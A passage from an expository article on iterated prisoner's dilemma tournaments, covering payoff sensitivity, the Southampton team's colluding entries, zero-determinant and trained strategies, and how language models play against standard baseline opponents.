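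Kretz tried 17 sets of payoffs, 11 of which satisfy both of the usual conditions. Always Defect won the round robin among the eight rules under all 17, with or without self-play. Half of the eight rules cooperate after a defection and half defect, so Always Defect averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round in a long match under the usual payoffs. Tit-For-Tat averages 2.25. Each rule would average the same against Random. Kretz also ran an elimination version in which below-average rules dropped out. With self-play, Tit-For-Tat won this version under the eight payoff sets in which T − R is no greater than P − S, which do not include the usual payoffs.

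In the pool of 32, Always Defect won the round robin under thirteen payoff sets and Grudger under the other four. The reason can be worked out from the instructions. In a long match, Always Defect averages (T + P)/2 a round across the pool. Grudger establishes lasting cooperation with the quarter of the rules that start by cooperating and continue after mutual cooperation. Against the rest it ends up defecting, and averages the same (T + P)/2. Its overall average is

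R/4 + (3/4) × (T + P)/2

Grudger therefore beats Always Defect in long matches when 2R > T + P. This condition holds for exactly the four payoff sets under which Kretz found that Grudger ranked first.

With the usual payoffs, 2R and T + P are both 6, so the long-run averages are equal. Always Defect finishes ahead only because Grudger loses an average of 2.25 points in the first two rounds. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.1 would put Grudger ahead in 200-round matches. Two payoff sets that satisfy the standard conditions can produce different winners, so Kretz advises anyone who uses the game as a model to check their conclusions with other payoffs.

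Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also used complete sets of rules, including two sets of 1,024. They argue that this provides variety "without the slightest subjective bias". Always Defect again won the round robin among the 32 rules, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Their main rankings, however, come from simulations in which successful strategies multiply. These produced two new winners:

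- **winner12** uses its own last move and the opponent's last two. It cooperates for two rounds, then cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The exception is that it defects if the opponent has defected twice in a row.
- **winner21** uses its own last two moves and the opponent's last one. It opens with a defection and a cooperation, then plays Tit-For-Tat, except that it keeps defecting if the opponent cooperated after winner21 had defected twice.

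winner21 also won when the two sets competed together, but it did less well in other pools, finishing 16th of 66 in one of them. Tit-For-Tat came 13th when Mathieu and Delahaye added it to the 1,024 rules that winner12 came from.

They also tested payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and reported much the same ranking in the pool of 66. This is weak evidence that payoffs don't matter, because it is only one alternative and it isn't a standard prisoner's dilemma (P equals S, and 2R equals T + S). Kretz's larger set of payoffs is a better test, and it changed the winners.

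A complete set avoids favouring anyone's ideas, but it fills the pool with rules that few people would submit. Only 8 of the 32 rules are nice. The share falls as memory grows, because more of a nice rule's instructions must be "cooperate". Among the 32,768 rules that remember the opponent's last three moves, one in sixteen is nice, compared with 39 of the 62 submissions to Axelrod's second tournament. In Kretz's pool of 128 rules, which remember the opponent's last two moves, the winner under the usual payoffs plays Tit-For-Tat for two rounds, then cooperates only if the opponent has just defected after cooperating the round before. It defects against anyone who has cooperated twice in a row, which works well only if many opponents don't retaliate.

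Complete sets also contain duplicates, because rules that differ only in instructions they never use behave identically. A rule that always defects, for example, never needs its instructions for what to do after its own cooperation. The pool of 32 has four copies each of Always Defect and Always Cooperate, but only one each of Tit-For-Tat and Grudger. Mathieu and Delahaye kept the duplicates because they found that doing so made very little difference, but in a plain round robin it can decide who comes first. Giving every set of instructions equal weight and giving every behaviour equal weight both seem neutral, but they rank Always Defect and Grudger in opposite orders. With one copy of each distinct behaviour, the pool has 26 entries. In long matches with the usual payoffs, Grudger then averages 3.23 points a round and Always Defect 3, because Always Defect has lost three copies of Always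 Cooperate that each gave it 5 points a round.

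## Entries designed or trained for a particular pool

Entrants have little chance to shape or prepare for a pool that is drawn at random or made up of a complete set of rules. In other tournaments, some organisers accept many programs from one entrant, researchers who introduce a new strategy often choose its opponents, and anyone with a copy of a software library can tune a program against opponents it will later meet.

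### The Southampton team

In 2004 Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, and his colleagues ran an anniversary version of Axelrod's tournaments. Unlike Axelrod, they invited researchers to enter several programs each. The tournament had 223 entries, according to both Grossman's *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004) and *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by rival entrants Slany and Kienreich. A group from the University of Southampton took the top three places.

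In the group's own account, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) report four teams of 28 programs, or 112 in total. Slany and Kienreich also count 112, just over half the pool, but Grossman reported that the group had submitted 60.

A team consists of a leader and its helpers. Each role has its own code, a fixed series of opening moves that the program plays whatever the opponent does. If a helper recognises its leader's code, it cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects. Two helpers that recognise each other both cooperate. A helper defects against anyone else for the rest of the match. A leader that meets a stranger cooperates twice to restore any cooperation its code disrupted, then plays an ordinary strategy such as Tit-For-Tat.

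Suppose the leader's code is C C D and the helper's is D C C. These codes are invented for illustration, and there is no noise:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 200 | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | C | C | D | D | D | D | 993 |
| Helper | D | C | C | C | C | C | 8 |
| | | | | | | | |
| Tit-For-Tat | C | D | C | C | D | D | 204 |
| Helper | D | C | C | D | D | D | 209 |

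One helper gives its leader 789 points more than it gives Tit-For-Tat. In Axelrod's first tournament, only about 490 points separated Tit-For-Tat from the lowest-scoring of the eight nice programs. A single helper could have put that program ahead of Tit-For-Tat, as long as it lost less than about 300 points by playing the code against everyone else.

Slany and Kienreich work out how many helpers a weaker leader needs. Suppose a leader averages B points a round against ordinary opponents and its best rival averages A. In a pool of n with m helpers, ignoring the opening codes, the leader finishes ahead when

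4m > (A − B) × (n − m)

Each helper gains the leader 4 points a round on the rival, because it gives the leader 5 and the rival 1. If A is 2.8, B is 2.6 and the pool has 100 entries, five helpers are enough. A group without a leader needs far more members. If they cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, they outscore outsiders only when they make up more than half the pool. Slany and Kienreich noticed that 112 is the smallest majority of 223, but decided this was probably a coincidence.

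Noise makes recognition harder. If each move flips with probability γ, the probability that two programs both complete a code of L moves without an error is (1 − γ)^(2L). At 10% noise this is 53% for three moves and 23% for seven. A short code is more likely to be completed without an error, but an outsider is also more likely to play it by accident. With three moves there are eight possible openings and the team uses two of them, so a random opening matches one of the codes a quarter of the time.

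The Southampton group dealt with this by using error-correcting codes, which add extra moves so that the receiver can recover the message despite some flips. In 2004 its programs encoded a four-move message in seven moves and could correct one error, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72%. The 2005 code used fifteen moves and could correct three errors, raising the chance to 89%.

Rogers and colleagues tested this longer code in a pool of eighteen well-known strategies with 10% noise. The leader played Tit-For-Tat against strangers, so comparing its score with that of the ordinary Tit-For-Tat in the same pool shows how much the team contributed. Gradual was always the highest-scoring strategy outside the team. Scores are in points per round.

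| Team | Leader | Ordinary Tit-For-Tat | Best outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team | – | 2.245 | 2.410 |
| Leader and one helper | 2.344 | 2.207 | 2.347 |
| Leader and two helpers | 2.427 | 2.168 | 2.298 |
| Leader and three helpers | 2.503 | 2.133 | 2.256 |
| Leader and four helpers | 2.568 | 2.103 | 2.218 |

Tit-For-Tat came sixth without a team, but a program that plays almost the same way against opponents outside its team came first with two helpers. The helpers also did well because they could keep cooperating with one another despite the noise. When there were three or four helpers, they took the places directly behind the program they helped.

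### Whether the team deserved to win

In the university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), a team member says that the solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". But according to Rogers and colleagues, the winning leader used Tit-For-Tat against outsiders. Its advantage over ordinary Tit-For-Tat came from the helpers. The claim of victory drew objections at once, including one from John Quiggin in the comments on Bertram's blog post about the result, *Iterated PD* (2004).

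Kendall told Grossman that the rules didn't forbid such a strategy. He also conceded that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the strategy would beat Tit-For-Tat in the original format. Both points seem right. The team didn't cheat, but its success shows what an entrant can do with many programs, while Axelrod's tournaments tested how well a single program does among programs written by other people. Submitting a helper that gives up its own points also makes sense only if its author cares about the leader's score.

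Slany and Kienreich had tried the same thing on a larger scale. They submitted a leader with 11,110 helpers, but the organisers admitted only one. Another of their leaders finished sixth with 96,291 points, behind the Southampton leader, which won with 117,057. They calculate that 100 more helpers would have raised their leader's score to 196,291 and the Southampton leader's to 137,057. Each helper would have closed the gap by 800 points, so on these figures 26 would have been enough to win.

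The many helpers also affected the order of the other entries. Grudger came fourth with 100,611 points, seven more than Omega TFT, an individual strategy by Slany and Kienreich that sometimes cooperates to end a run of retaliation. Grudger never tries to restore cooperation, and trying to do so with a Southampton helper only loses points. Slany and Kienreich also note that Grudger had played 0.92% more than Omega TFT, which is more than enough to account for the seven points.

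For 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs and added a separate league with one program per team. These limits don't stop entrants from using false names. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich had submitted a disguised leader and helper under the name of an invented Romanian student, and nobody noticed. In 2005 they suspected that the winner of the single-program league had secret helpers, because two low-ranked programs kept cooperating with it while it defected. But the same two programs also cooperated with Omega TFT, which had no arrangement with them, so they concluded that their suspicion was probably wrong.

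They also proved that no program can examine the code of any two strategies and always determine whether one will give points to the other in this way. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. The proof matters less for an organiser, who can set a time limit, play the match and see who gives points away. But the organiser still can't tell from the moves whether the strategies' authors planned it.

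A practical check is to recalculate the average scores and the ranking with one entrant's programs left out at a time. Au (2006) did this for the 2005 competition in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*. If a leader falls sharply when its author's other entries are left out, its high rank depended on those entries.

### Zero-determinant strategies in a small pool

Even without collusion, an organiser can favour a strategy by choosing opponents that suit it. This is a risk whenever researchers use a small tournament to introduce a new idea, as they did with zero-determinant strategies.

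In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which let a player force a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) describes two types. Equalizer strategies fix the opponent's score at a chosen value. Extortion strategies guarantee that the player's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 point a round exceeds the opponent's surplus by a fixed percentage.

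ZD-Extort-2, for example, gets twice its opponent's surplus. If x is its own average per round and y is the opponent's, then

x − 1 = 2(y − 1)

ZD-GTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy, measures from the 3 points of mutual cooperation instead:

x − 3 = 2(y − 3)

ZD-GTFT-2 therefore loses twice as much as its opponent whenever cooperation is incomplete. The long-run scores below follow from the two equations and the usual payoffs. Each cell gives the row strategy's points per round, then the opponent's.

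| | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-For-Tat | ZD-Extort-2 | ZD-GTFT-2 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ZD-Extort-2** | 3.50, 2.25 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.77 |
| **ZD-GTFT-2** | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.78, 1.89 | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.67, 2.33 | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.29 |

ZD-GTFT-2 has a higher average than ZD-Extort-2, even though it never scores more than its opponent here and ZD-Extort-2 never scores less. This is partly because of their matches with Tit-For-Tat, which always gets the same long-run score as its opponent, so x equals y. Equal scores satisfy the extortioner's equation only when both players get 1, which means mutual defection, but they satisfy the generous equation when both get 3.

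Which of the two strategies does better still depends on the pool. ZD-Extort-2 earns half a point more per round than ZD-GTFT-2 against Always Cooperate, but 2 points less against Tit-For-Tat. Against a mix of these two opponents, ZD-Extort-2 scores higher only if there are more than four Always Cooperate entries for each Tit-For-Tat.

A few weeks after Press and Dyson's paper, Stewart and Plotkin (2012) published the results of their 19-entry tournament in a commentary, *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. ZD-GTFT-2 had the highest score. According to *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), the extortionate entries did about as well as Always Defect, while generous strategies had higher average payoffs. The same paper calls a strategy "invincible" if its long-run average payoff is never lower than its opponent's. Tit-For-Tat, Always Defect and the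 extortion strategies all qualify, so knowing that a strategy is invincible does little to predict its rank on points.

Small tournaments like this may show that a type of strategy can win, but not that it usually will. Glynatsi and colleagues write that the success of zero-determinant strategies has not generally held up in later work. The advantage of generosity over extortion is better supported. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a tournament of 204 strategies in which the entries with the most match wins behaved extortionately and were often stuck in mutual defection. The highest scorers extorted many of the lower-ranked entries but not one another.

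People also resist extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) paired volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners.

### Training against a library

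Instead of inventing a rule and then looking for opponents it can beat, researchers can start with the opponents and let a computer search for a rule. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with the Axelrod library. They first chose a general form for the strategy, such as:

- **A lookup table**, which lists a move for each possible combination of certain earlier moves. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 uses the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Six moves make 2^6 = 64 combinations, so training has to fill in 64 entries.
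- **A finite state machine**, which is always in one of a small number of states, such as 16. Its state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and its next state.
- **A neural network**, which calculates the next move from 17 facts about the match, including recent moves and each player's total number of defections.

An evolutionary algorithm then set the parameters of most of these strategies. With the default settings, it works like this:

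1. Start with 40 candidates.
2. Play each candidate against every training opponent many times and calculate its average score.
3. Keep the ten best.
4. Fill the other 30 places with variants of them, made by combining candidates and randomly changing some parameters.
5. Repeat for 500 generations.

The training opponents largely determine which strategies the algorithm finds. When Harper and colleagues limited it to tables that use only the previous round, it produced Grudger rather than Tit-For-Tat. Training for a high score also didn't produce extortion strategies, possibly because several of the training opponents retaliate harshly.

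Harper and colleagues then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200-round matches, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first eleven places. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 led with an average of 2.955 points a round. The best hand-designed strategy, DBS, averaged 2.857, and Tit-For-Tat never won.

The strategies that won the most matches again did not score the most points. Always Defect won about 162 of its 175 matches and ZD-Extort-2 about 146, but neither was among the fifteen highest scorers. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won only about 48. The leading trained strategies never defect first, so they earn 3 points a round with one another, and they make their extra points from weaker opponents that do defect first. One of the simpler trained strategies, which also never defects first, gains these points by always defecting again once it has defected while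 its opponent cooperated. An opponent that provokes it and then returns to cooperation therefore keeps losing points.

### When the training opponents are also the test

The tournament entries and the training opponents came from the same library. Harper and colleagues trained most of the strategies on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other entries, so the two pools overlap heavily but not completely.

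A high score against known opponents shows that training worked, but not how much of the program's skill would carry over to opponents it has never met. All 50,000 repetitions used the same 176 strategies, so they make it almost certain that trained strategies lead this pool but don't test them against new opponents. The comparison with hand-designed strategies is also uneven, because most of their designers couldn't practise against this collection.

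The result still means something despite the overlap, because a table with 64 entries can't hold a separate plan for each of some 170 opponents. Training must therefore find responses that work against many of them, though some of these responses may depend on quirks that are common in the library and rare elsewhere.

The word "dominant" in the title of Harper and colleagues' paper is too strong in its technical sense. In game theory, a dominant strategy is at least as good as any other against every opponent, and Axelrod's first proposition shows that no such strategy exists when the future matters enough. Harper and colleagues also claimed that their preprint contained "the best performing strategies" for the game, but the published introduction omits that sentence. In the published paper, they say that the best parameters will depend on the pool of opponents.

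### Transfer to other settings

Harper and colleagues ran a second tournament in which each move had a 5% chance of flipping. They had trained some strategies with this much noise and others without it, which allows a comparison of two pairs with the same general form:

| Strategy | Noise in training | Points per round without noise | Points per round with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 | None | 2.952 | 2.375 |
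| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 5% | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Evolved ANN 5 | None | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | 5% | 2.864 | 2.534 |

Training the finite state machines (FSM) with noise lowered their score by 0.033 points a round in the tournament without noise and raised it by 0.140 in the one with noise. For the neural networks (ANN), it lowered the score by 0.048 and raised it by 0.124. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won the tournament without noise but fell out of the top fifteen when moves could flip.

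A likely reason is that noise exposes a program to more situations during training. When two nice programs play without noise, neither defects, so the match can't improve how they respond to defection. With noise, flipped moves produce defections in almost every match. Still, a third noise-trained strategy, a version of the lookup table that sometimes chooses at random, came only eleventh in the noisy tournament. DBS won that tournament without training, although it doesn't win when the noise is 1%.

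Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 also ranked near the top in all four types of randomly drawn tournament. This is good evidence that it copes with different conditions, although those pools came from the same library too.

A different training goal can produce very different behaviour. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained some strategies to take over a population in which successful strategies replace others. Some of these developed handshakes, opening moves by which copies recognise each other, much like the codes the Southampton group wrote by hand. The handshakes helped them resist invaders. In the 176-strategy tournament, two of the handshaking strategies were among the fifteen with the most match wins, but neither was among the fifteen highest scorers. The best invaders in the 2018 study were strategies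 trained to score as many points as possible, so some of what they had learned for tournaments also worked in evolving populations.

The 2025 reruns of Axelrod's second tournament come closer to testing trained strategies against unseen opponents, because the library version that Harper and colleagues used contained only a few of the 1980 programs. Trained strategies did well when the whole library joined the 1980 entries, but most of that pool still came from the library. When trained strategies joined the 1980 pool one at a time, none won, even though they filled the top eleven places in another pool. They may still have ranked high.

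A stricter test would split the library before training, using one part to train strategies and the other for the tournament. Each family of similar strategies, such as the ten versions of the majority rule, would have to stay within one part. Otherwise, a trained strategy could meet near copies of its training opponents in a tournament meant to test it against new ones.

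## What standard opponents reveal about a new agent

An average score over a large pool measures how well a new agent does overall, but not what it does well or badly. Matches against the five baselines are easier to interpret because each baseline follows a known rule. Anyone can calculate the best possible score against that rule, and the size of an agent's shortfall often identifies its mistake. This helps most with agents such as language models, which have no short decision rule to read.

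### The best score against each baseline

These are the best possible scores over 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs and no noise:

| Opponent | Best score | How to get it | What the match tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1,000 | Defect in every round | Whether the agent exploits an opponent that never retaliates |
| Always Defect | 200 | Defect in every round | Whether the agent protects itself |
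| Tit-For-Tat | 602 | Cooperate for 199 rounds, then defect | Whether the agent can keep and restore cooperation |
| Grudger | 602 | Cooperate for 199 rounds, then defect | What a single defection costs the agent |
| Random | 600 on average | Defect in every round | Whether the agent notices that its opponent doesn't respond |

The two scores of 602 each include 2 extra points for defecting in the last round. An agent that doesn't know the match length can't plan that defection, so 600 is a fairer target.

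Subtracting the scores in the earlier score matrix from these gives each baseline's shortfalls:

| Shortfall of ↓ against → | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit-For-Tat | Grudger | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Cooperate** | 400 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 300 |
| **Always Defect** | 0 | 0 | 398 | 398 | 0 |
| **Tit-For-Tat** | 400 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 150.75 |
| **Grudger** | 400 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
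| **Random** | 200 | 100 | 150.25 | 495 | 150 |

Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Random ignore the agent's moves, so the shortfall against each of them depends only on how often the agent cooperated. Each cooperative move loses 2 points against Always Cooperate, 1 point against Always Defect and an average of 1.5 points against Random. Tit-For-Tat's shortfall of 150.75 against Random therefore means it cooperated in about half the rounds, while Grudger's shortfall of 3 means it cooperated twice on average.

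Against Tit-For-Tat, an agent's score also depends on the pattern of its defections. An agent that defects k times in a row and then returns to cooperation loses 2k − 1 points. It loses 1 point for a single defection and 19 for ten in a row, but an agent that never returns to cooperation loses 398. An agent can therefore defect briefly several times and still score only slightly less than one that always cooperates.

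A nice agent never has to restore cooperation with Tit-For-Tat, because neither player defects. Testing whether an agent can restore cooperation requires noise or an opponent that defects first, such as Suspicious Tit-For-Tat. Against that opponent, Always Cooperate scored 597 points, Tit-For-Tat 500 and Grudger 203.

The score against Grudger can reveal when the agent first defected. If the agent first defects in round t and then keeps defecting, it scores 202 + 2t points. A first defection in round 10 gives 222 points, and one in round 100 gives 402. The score is lower if the agent cooperates after Grudger starts to retaliate.

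### Scores that need a second opponent

Always Defect gets the best possible score against Random, even though it plays the same way against every opponent. A good score against Random therefore doesn't prove that a new agent adapts to its opponent. The score is stronger evidence of this if the agent also does well against Tit-For-Tat, which rewards cooperation.

Even that combination can mislead, because Grudger scores 597 against Random and 600 against Tit-For-Tat without identifying which one it is playing. Its match with Suspicious Tit-For-Tat shows this, since Grudger keeps defecting against an opponent that would have returned to cooperation.

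Since Tit-For-Tat never outscores Grudger against any baseline, a test with only these five favours permanent retaliation and includes nothing that rewards forgiveness.

The scores against Always Cooperate and Grudger also have to be read together, because an agent can tell the two apart only by defecting, which can gain 400 points against the first and lose 396 against the second. Waiting before the test doesn't avoid the loss. An agent that first defects in round t, and defects from then on, has these shortfalls:

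- against Always Cooperate: 2(t − 1)
- against Grudger: 400 − 2t

If an agent defects from some round onward, its shortfalls against Always Cooperate and Grudger add up to 398, whichever round it starts in. If it never defects, they add up to 402. No agent can have a combined shortfall below 398. A shortfall of 400 against Always Cooperate is therefore not necessarily a mistake, since the agent may be cooperating to avoid retaliation from Grudger.

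### Response rates and fingerprints

Scores combine many decisions, so researchers also calculate response rates, which are the percentages of times an agent cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Known rules have these rates when there is no noise:

| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
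| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-For-Tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grudger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Tit-For-Tat and Grudger differ only in what they do after a round in which they defected and their opponent cooperated.

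A match shows how often an agent cooperates after a given outcome only if that outcome occurs. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit Always Cooperate, Tit-For-Tat, Grudger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift equally well. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' moves with four known rules and often found that several rules fitted the same ten rounds. It therefore reports which rule a model's play resembles, without claiming that the model follows it.

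Fingerprints, developed by the mathematician Daniel Ashlock and colleagues, test an agent against a continuous range of opponents. In each round, the opponent cooperates regardless of the history with probability x, defects regardless with probability y, and otherwise plays Tit-For-Tat. The fingerprint is the agent's long-run average score for every combination of x and y. Four of the baselines are special cases:

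- x = 1 is Always Cooperate
- y = 1 is Always Defect
- x = y = 0 is Tit-For-Tat
- x = y = ½ is Random

Tit-For-Tat's fingerprint is (3x² + 5xy + y²)/(x + y)² when x and y are not both zero. Grudger's is 1 + 4x whenever y is above zero, because the opponent eventually defects and Grudger then defects for good. Against Random, Grudger averages 3 points a round and Tit-For-Tat averages 2.25. But if x and y are both 0.1, so that the opponent plays Tit-For-Tat 80% of the time, Grudger averages 1.4 and Tit-For-Tat still averages 2.25. Grudger outscores Tit-For-Tat only when the opponent plays randomly much of the time, and a single match against Random can't show this.

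A fingerprint needs long matches against many opponents. These matches take little compute for a short program but a lot for a language model, so most studies of language models use a few opponents and short matches.

### What a cooperation rate hides

Researchers test a language model by putting the rules and the history of play in a prompt and asking for the next move. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) did this with Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5, and found that the models tended to cooperate more than people do. All the opponents moved at random, a limitation noted in the paper. Defecting is always the better reply to such an opponent, so the models' cooperation could reflect either goodwill or a failure to notice that it had no effect on the opponent's moves.

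A wider range of opponents helps to separate these explanations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models faced 13 fixed strategies, including all five baselines. Each match lasted ten rounds, a length given in the prompt, and neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect".

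The paper's main result is that cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The rates pool ten different games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The response rates, also pooled, show that models with similar totals can behave very differently:

| Model | Overall cooperation (%) | After opponent cooperated (%) | After opponent defected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
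| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 35.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 14B cooperated about equally often, but Ministral was nearly five times as likely to cooperate after its opponent defected. LLaMA 3.3 70B was more likely to cooperate after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated, so an opponent could do well by defecting against it. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated about as often as LLaMA overall, but was more likely to do so after its opponent cooperated.

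Results against individual baselines show whether a model exploits an opponent that never retaliates, which the response rates don't show. The strongest Claude models cooperated with Always Cooperate in every round, scoring 30 of a possible 50 points, but protected themselves against Always Defect by cooperating much less. GPT-5 Nano defected against almost everyone. A model that always defected would score all 50 points against Always Cooperate, but only 14 of a possible 32 against Tit-For-Tat or Grudger.

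The overall cooperation rates also depend on the opponents. The strongest models played only fixed strategies, once each per game, while the cheaper ones also played other language models, many of which defected often. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated on the previous move 72% of the time, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, and responded to it and to defection at its own usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 51% of these rounds instead of 37%. Opus cooperated in 68%. Nearly half the gap between them could therefore come from the opponents' moves, although some of those moves were reactions to the models. The comparison overstates the difference between the two models, though Affonso treats the gap as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative.

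The list of 13 strategies also contains near duplicates. Tit-For-Tat, its generous and suspicious versions, and a strategy called "mirror" all copy the opponent's last move most or all of the time, so an average over the list gives this kind of opponent more weight than Always Cooperate or Always Defect.

The paper's "grudge-holder" label also needs care, because it applies to any model that cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 3% of the time after defection. Tit-For-Tat meets both conditions, with rates of 100% and 0%, although it forgives as soon as its opponent cooperates. The Gemini 3 models that received this label might be playing like Grudger or like Tit-For-Tat. To find out, researchers would need to measure how each model responds when an opponent defects once and then keeps cooperating.

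Announcing the match length produced another difference that can't be seen in an average. Across the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate went from 56% to 57%. Gemini's last-round defection is part of the best reply to both Tit-For-Tat and Grudger, but it changes only one move in ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 61% to 32%, so the 57% last-round cooperation rate given in the paper's summary for Anthropic's frontier models fits only three of the four.

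### Whether the model knows whom it is playing

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines a model's beliefs as well as its moves, because a model can make the right move for the wrong reason. The model tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is fairly small and writes out its reasoning. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the five baselines. The prompt listed the ten most recent rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%, but it left out the name of the game and the opponent's strategy.

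The researchers interrupted the written reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was using, and what the next move should be. They took the answers from the probabilities that the model assigned to each option. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after all of it:

| Opponent | Correct opponent, before (%) | Correct opponent, after (%) | Probability of best move, before (%) | Probability of best move, after (%) |
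|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1.7 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 83.3 |
| Always Defect | 90.6 | 96.0 | 34.2 | 93.6 |
| Random | 0.0 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 86.8 |
| Grudger | 9.7 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 87.9 |
| Tit-For-Tat | 49.3 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

After reasoning, the model chooses the best move with an average probability of 77% across the five opponents, while Always Defect would score about 79%. Always Defect would be right in every round against three of the opponents and in every round but the first against Grudger, since the study's figures apparently count defection as the best move once Grudger starts retaliating. Only the match against Tit-For-Tat shows how badly indiscriminate defection can perform.

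Against Tit-For-Tat, reasoning halved the probability of the best move. The model defected more as the game went on, and Tit-For-Tat copied it. The last ten rounds then contained mostly mutual defection, which looks the same as a match with Always Defect. The model increasingly concluded that it was playing Always Defect and defected again. In 94.6% of the rounds where it misidentified Tit-For-Tat, the model had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning.

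The match with Random shows why identification and good play need separate measurements. The model recognised Random 26% of the time, little better than the 20% expected from guessing, but usually made the best move because it tended to defect when unsure. Grudger was also hard to recognise, because it looks like Always Cooperate before the agent defects and like Always Defect once ten rounds of retaliation have filled the visible history. A wrong answer may therefore be a reasonable reading of incomplete evidence.

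This model also exploited Always Cooperate, unlike the strongest Claude models in Affonso's study. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the other 23, earning 136 of a possible 150 points. The same approach would have lost it points against Grudger.

### Winning matches against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a much larger set of opponents, entering language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. The paper's text doesn't name the models. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and every pair played 20 times. The paper concludes that the models did as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better.

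Its evidence consists of matches won and the difference between the two players' scores, not average points. Entries with many wins often rank low on points, so these results don't show that language models would have beaten Tit-For-Tat in a tournament like Axelrod's.

Results for each kind of opponent are more informative than total wins, which don't reflect the models' success in cooperating because a match of steady mutual cooperation ends in a draw. The models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies and defected more against strategies that defected often. They won fewer matches against strategies that adapted to them.

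Some of the paper's other figures can't be right under its stated payoffs. The paper reports that a model averaged 4.25 points while cooperating 81.4% of the time against fixed strategies. Even if the opponent had cooperated in every round, the model would have averaged only 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points.

### The effect of wording

Unlike a simple program, a language model may play differently when the game is described differently. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with four models, ten-round matches and 30 runs per condition. They told each model to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in its opponent's play. They presented the instructions as ordinary sentences, a bulleted list or a table, with only small differences in wording.

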